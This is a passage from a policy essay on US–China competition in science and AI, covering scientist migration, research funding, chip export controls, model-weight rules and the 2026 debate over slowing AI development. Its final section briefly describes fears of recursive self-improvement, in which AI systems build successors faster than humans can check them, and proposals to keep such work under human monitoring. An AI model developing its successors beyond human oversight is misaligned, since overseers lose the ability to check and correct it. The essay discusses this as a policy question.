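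In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent now avoided applying for them. These are stated fears and intentions, and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. The team also tracked moves through the affiliations on published papers and found a steady rise in departures to China. That trend is measured rather than self-reported, but it began before the China Initiative, and better jobs in China could explain part of it.

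Two studies with comparison groups come closer to isolating the effect. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began in 2018, those who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those with partners in other countries. The gap was larger when the measure of productivity took citations into account. The pandemic could have contributed, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries did.

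In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publications to show that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic. Those who did come became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. They estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment reduced the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 per cent. They found no comparable loss among researchers in China, even though those researchers were citing American work less.

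The earlier numerical example helps show the size of these losses. If all American research slowed by 2 to 6 per cent, which is much more than the study found, and rivals normally take two years to learn of an improvement, restrictions would make up the loss by delaying rivals only about two to seven more weeks. On these figures the damage so far is modest, and a policy that slowed China could justify it. The calculation leaves out the students who never came, whose absence may matter more over a career. Nobody seems to have measured how long research security rules delay China.

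Hu cites a Quincy Institute report that joint US–Chinese papers fell by 20 per cent from 2017 to 2024 while China continued to climb in rankings of research quality. This counts against the hope that less contact would visibly slow China, although China might have climbed faster if collaboration had not declined.

About 90 per cent of Chinese citizens who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 still lived there in early 2017, according to *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan et al., 2022). This figure predates the China Initiative, so it serves as a baseline. The Institute of International Education counted about 266,000 Chinese students in 2024–25, down 29 per cent from the peak of 373,000 five years earlier. Total foreign enrolment reached a record of nearly 1.2 million in 2024–25 because more Indian students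 enrolled, but the institute's survey for autumn 2025 found 17 per cent fewer new foreign students.

### Did the country run faster?

Running faster takes money as well as people. The OECD reported in March 2025 that China's spending on research and development had reached 96 per cent of the American level in 2023, up from 72 per cent ten years earlier, after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. In 2023 spending grew by 8.7 per cent in China and 1.7 per cent in the United States. China's statistics bureau reported a further 8.9 per cent rise in 2024, to 3.63 trillion yuan.

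Companies pay for most American research and development, but they concentrate on products. Fundamental research depends much more on Congress, which delivered little of the large sums it promised in 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act authorised $17.8 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2026. An authorisation sets a ceiling, and Congress decides the actual amount separately.

| Fiscal year | NSF budget |
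|---|---|
| 2022 | $8.84 billion |
| 2025 | $9.06 billion |
| 2026, Trump's request | $3.9 billion |
| 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion |
| 2027, to 11 December | Fiscal 2026 level |

Congress rejected the proposed cut of more than half to the foundation's budget and gave NIH a small increase, to about $48.7 billion. But the foundation still received less in 2026 than in 2022, even before adjusting for inflation, and about half of what the act had authorised. The stopgap law that blocked the OMB rule also holds agencies at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Budget totals don't show the disruption caused by interrupted grants. The second Trump administration has paused or ended billions of dollars' worth of grants across the government, according to CRS's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants*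 (2026). A laboratory that loses its grant halfway through may have to dismiss staff even if the agency spends the money elsewhere.

Visa policy also moved away from the committee's advice, which was to make it easier for foreign graduates to stay. A 2020 proclamation still bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke Chinese students' visas "aggressively", including those of students in critical fields. In August, however, Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on many new applications for the H-1B work visa, which foreign graduates often need to work in the country.

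Chinese universities are meanwhile recruiting leading scientists. Tsinghua has hired Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, from the University of California, Berkeley, according to Chinese Press. American scientists could still work with Yaghi under the foundation's ban, because Tsinghua is not on the lists, but the OMB rule would forbid them to use federal money to do so.

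## Does "run faster" hold for AI chips and AI models?

In September 2022, shortly before the National Academies' report restated the run-faster argument, the White House dropped part of it. American export controls had long followed a "sliding scale", under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. On 16 September Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected that goal for advanced logic and memory chips and called for "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The report came out on 29 September. On 7 October the Commerce Department announced the chip controls, which put broad limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

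Sullivan also wanted to run faster. Research investment and foreign talent were the first two of his speech's four pillars, and protecting technology was the third. But he had a new view of controls, which was that they could weaken an adversary over time as well as keep it from acquiring a technology. He reached this conclusion after allied restrictions forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment.

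### What the controls restrict

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also covered the machines that make advanced chips, and Americans needed permission to help Chinese factories produce those chips. Many of the limits applied to foreign companies that use American technology. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* explains that this could work because all high-end chips had some connection to the United States and China had no home-made substitutes of equal quality.

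Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. A developer with weaker chips needs more of them, more electricity and more engineering to link them. The controls were meant to limit how much of this training Chinese developers could do, and to stop Chinese factories from making substitute chips. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), a sceptical think tank commentary, described the aim as freezing China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

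### What the committee expected

The 2022 committee doubted that broad controls on AI could succeed. It wrote that AI was already everywhere and that the United States was "not in a position to lock this technology away". Trying to do so might cut Americans off from progress elsewhere and shift leadership towards countries with looser rules. In Finding 5, the committee called AI a notable example of a technology with "limited infrastructure barriers", because storing and transmitting data had become cheap.

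In its case study of AI, the committee was less confident. It named high-performance computing and large, high-quality datasets as possible barriers to entry and acknowledged that some AI applications might cost more than any single company or country could afford.

The report's chapter on microelectronics described an industry that a government could plausibly control. Taiwanese companies earned 63 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking and South Korean companies 18 per cent. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The National Academies treated this concentration mainly as a danger to American supplies and did not ask whether it gave the United States and its allies a way to restrict AI.

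"Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage" draws a run-faster lesson from the chip industry. When Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones in the 1980s, the Pentagon paid half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium. The government also restricted Japanese trade, which helped new manufacturers emerge in South Korea and Taiwan. The American share of the market recovered, but much of the manufacturing did not return. North America had 40 per cent of the world's chip fabrication capacity in 1990 and 11 per cent in 2019.

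### Is computing power a barrier?

Staying at the frontier of AI has become very expensive. Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, so its annual rate of spending had grown about 90-fold. The committee was right that data had become cheap to store and move, but computation turned out to be the large expense.

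In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that outsiders had guessed higher (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Both men still considered computing power, or compute, vital.

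The two claims fit together because researchers find better algorithms by testing many ideas, and the tests need chips. In a simple model from Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A laboratory that kept its researchers but lost half its research compute would then progress at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 per cent, of its earlier rate.

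Finding 5 was wrong about leading in AI but partly right about following the leaders. A company with few chips can often reproduce last year's model once the method is known, but it will struggle to run the experiments needed to develop a new one.

### Withholding a chip is different from withholding an idea

A secret algorithm needs to leak only once, because all of a rival's engineers can then use it. But a smuggler who delivers a thousand chips supplies only the computing power of those chips, and the next thousand will be as hard to get.

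Secrecy delays a rival's copying, while chip controls can also reduce what the rival invents for itself. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a leader makes 10 improvements a year and its rival makes 9. Controls reduce the leader's sales, and therefore its research, but they reduce the rival's research more.

| Case | Leader's improvements a year | Rival's improvements a year | Annual growth of the gap |
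|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Controls work | 9.5 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Rival builds its own chip industry | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

The leader gains 1.5 more improvements per year while the controls work than it would have without them, and 0.5 fewer per year after the rival recovers. Four years of working controls would therefore give the leader 6 extra improvements, and the rival would need twelve years after recovering to cancel them out, so controls can be worthwhile even if everyone expects them to fail eventually.

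The result changes if the controls push the rival to build a better chip industry than it otherwise would have. If the rival reaches 10 improvements a year, the gap shrinks by 0.5 each year instead of growing by 1, and the leader's extra 6 improvements are gone in four years.

### Sell, restrict or do both

In December 2024, after two years of enforcing the controls, Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". She said the United States had to "run faster" and that federal investment in chipmaking mattered more than export controls, which she regarded as speed bumps. That description is compatible with the table, where temporary controls still help, but her department had tightened the controls earlier that month.

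Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, argues for selling to China on the grounds that tighter controls would speed up the country's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026). Critics made a similar argument in 2022, summarised in CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. They said the controls would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had lacked and needed to catch up with Nvidia.

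The weak point in the argument for selling chips to China is that sales can create dependence only if the Chinese government allows it. Beijing was already trying to build a complete domestic chip industry before the controls began, as the 2022 committee noted, and it now discourages its companies from buying American chips.

Anthropic argues for strict controls. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that in July 2026 the company urged Washington to tighten them and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The chip controls Anthropic supports do not stop a rival from distilling a model it can query. Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake, because Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

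The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, wanted the United States to run faster and also restrict exports. Its 2021 final report proposed raising federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment to keep China at least two generations behind. These controls come close to the Corson panel's "high walls around narrow areas". They also meet the panel's test about other suppliers if the allies cooperate, and the Netherlands and Japan both introduced equipment controls in 2023.

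### What have the controls achieved?

The controls do seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than the millions Nvidia was selling.

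Rhodium Group estimated how the gap might develop under two policies. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, Washington lets China rent American chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it stops smuggling and remote access, and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

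| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Even if strict controls caused China's chip industry to succeed, and a friendlier policy would have kept it weak, these projections imply a fivefold American advantage in 2030 under either policy. If the projections are right, Huang's argument has to rest on what happens after 2030, or on the revenue and influence that American companies would lose in the meantime.

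A large advantage in compute produces a smaller advantage in research speed. Under Tadepalli's formula, a country with equally good researchers but a fifth of the leader's research compute would progress at 48 per cent of the leader's rate, and one with a seventeenth would progress at 28 per cent. Such a country could also copy some of the leader's discoveries.

That may be why Chinese models have stayed close despite the shortage of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described the company as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Opponents of the controls can reasonably call this a failure, since Sullivan wanted the largest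 possible lead. But nobody can observe how close Chinese models would be if their developers could have bought chips freely.

Smuggling also makes the controls hard to judge. A 2025 think tank study estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, often legally. The Commerce Department investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, over the supply of American compute to Chinese customers, and put it and six other Southeast Asian entities on its restricted list in November 2026. Rhodium treats closing these routes as a precondition for either policy.

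Export controls cost American companies money, but the losses are hard to see in Nvidia's results. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $130.5 billion two years later, and about 13 per cent of the later figure came from China. While demand for its chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can usually sell elsewhere what it may not sell in China. Other suppliers are less protected from lost sales in China. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that firms cut off from Chinese customers by earlier export controls lost market value, profits and jobs.

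### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Commerce tightens the chip limits after Nvidia designs weaker versions for China |
| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China |
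| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the diffusion rule |
| August 2025 | Trump allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to sales of the stronger H200, with a 25 per cent cut |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts remote access and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule |

Taking a share of the revenue fits neither theory. If the H200 would help the Chinese military, a payment to the Treasury does not reduce the danger. If it would not, the payment is only a tax on an American exporter.

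The November 2026 rule tightened export controls again. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure export rules use for chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an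 exception for many American-owned buyers.

Members of Congress have tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it in its defence bill for fiscal 2026, but negotiators removed it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law by December.

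### Model weights and company secrets

A trained model is a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Weights are very expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing, so export controls have the same trouble containing them as they do containing ideas.

The diffusion rule would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. It exempted published weights because licensing cannot restrict access to files that anyone can download. The November 2026 rule removed this special category for weights, although general limits on dealings with restricted parties still apply. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that the threshold was already out of date, because most of the Claude models of 2026 would have fallen below it. IT之家 reported that Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ as the threshold for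 regulating large developers.

The government briefly tried a much stricter control in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it would have to turn the models off for all customers to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A measure aimed at foreigners had disabled the product for Americans too, which was the kind of harm the 2022 committee had feared from restricting a platform.

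Reagan's directive, NSDD-189, did not protect Anthropic because it does not cover unpublished research that a company funds itself. A company that intends to publish can rely on the fundamental research exclusion in the export rules, but the leading AI developers now keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

The run-faster argument is weaker for AI. When American companies hide their algorithms from each other, the country loses much of the benefit that the Corson panel expected from openness, whatever the government does. And if algorithms account for most recent progress, a company's most valuable asset is knowledge that an employee can memorize and take elsewhere. Chip controls don't directly protect that knowledge, though they limit what a rival can do with it.

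### Should the leader slow down?

In 2026 many people in the AI industry began to question whether a leader should run as fast as it can. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors faster than people can check them. Kaplan wrote that developers must not allow this without human oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that each laboratory set limits on the strength of its models and exceed them only when it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

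Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for both an AI slowdown and tighter controls. In a September 2026 essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Tighter controls would let the leader slow down more without its lead shrinking. In the earlier illustration, the leader can slow from 10 improvements a year to 9 if the rival makes 9, and to 7 if controls hold the rival to 7.

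In November Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese models are still about seven months behind, one wait would use up between a quarter and a half of the lead, and several in a row could eliminate it unless China slowed as well.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities such a lead would involve, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead has the same gap, because it sets no point at which the United States would be far enough ahead to give up some of its advantage for safety.

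The 2022 committee thought the leader in AI would have the best chance to shape international rules, including limits on the technology's development. China would also have to accept those rules. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to throttle China's progress to win a mutual deal. On that view, the United States would use controls to bring China to an agreement, and could not also count on a permanent lead.
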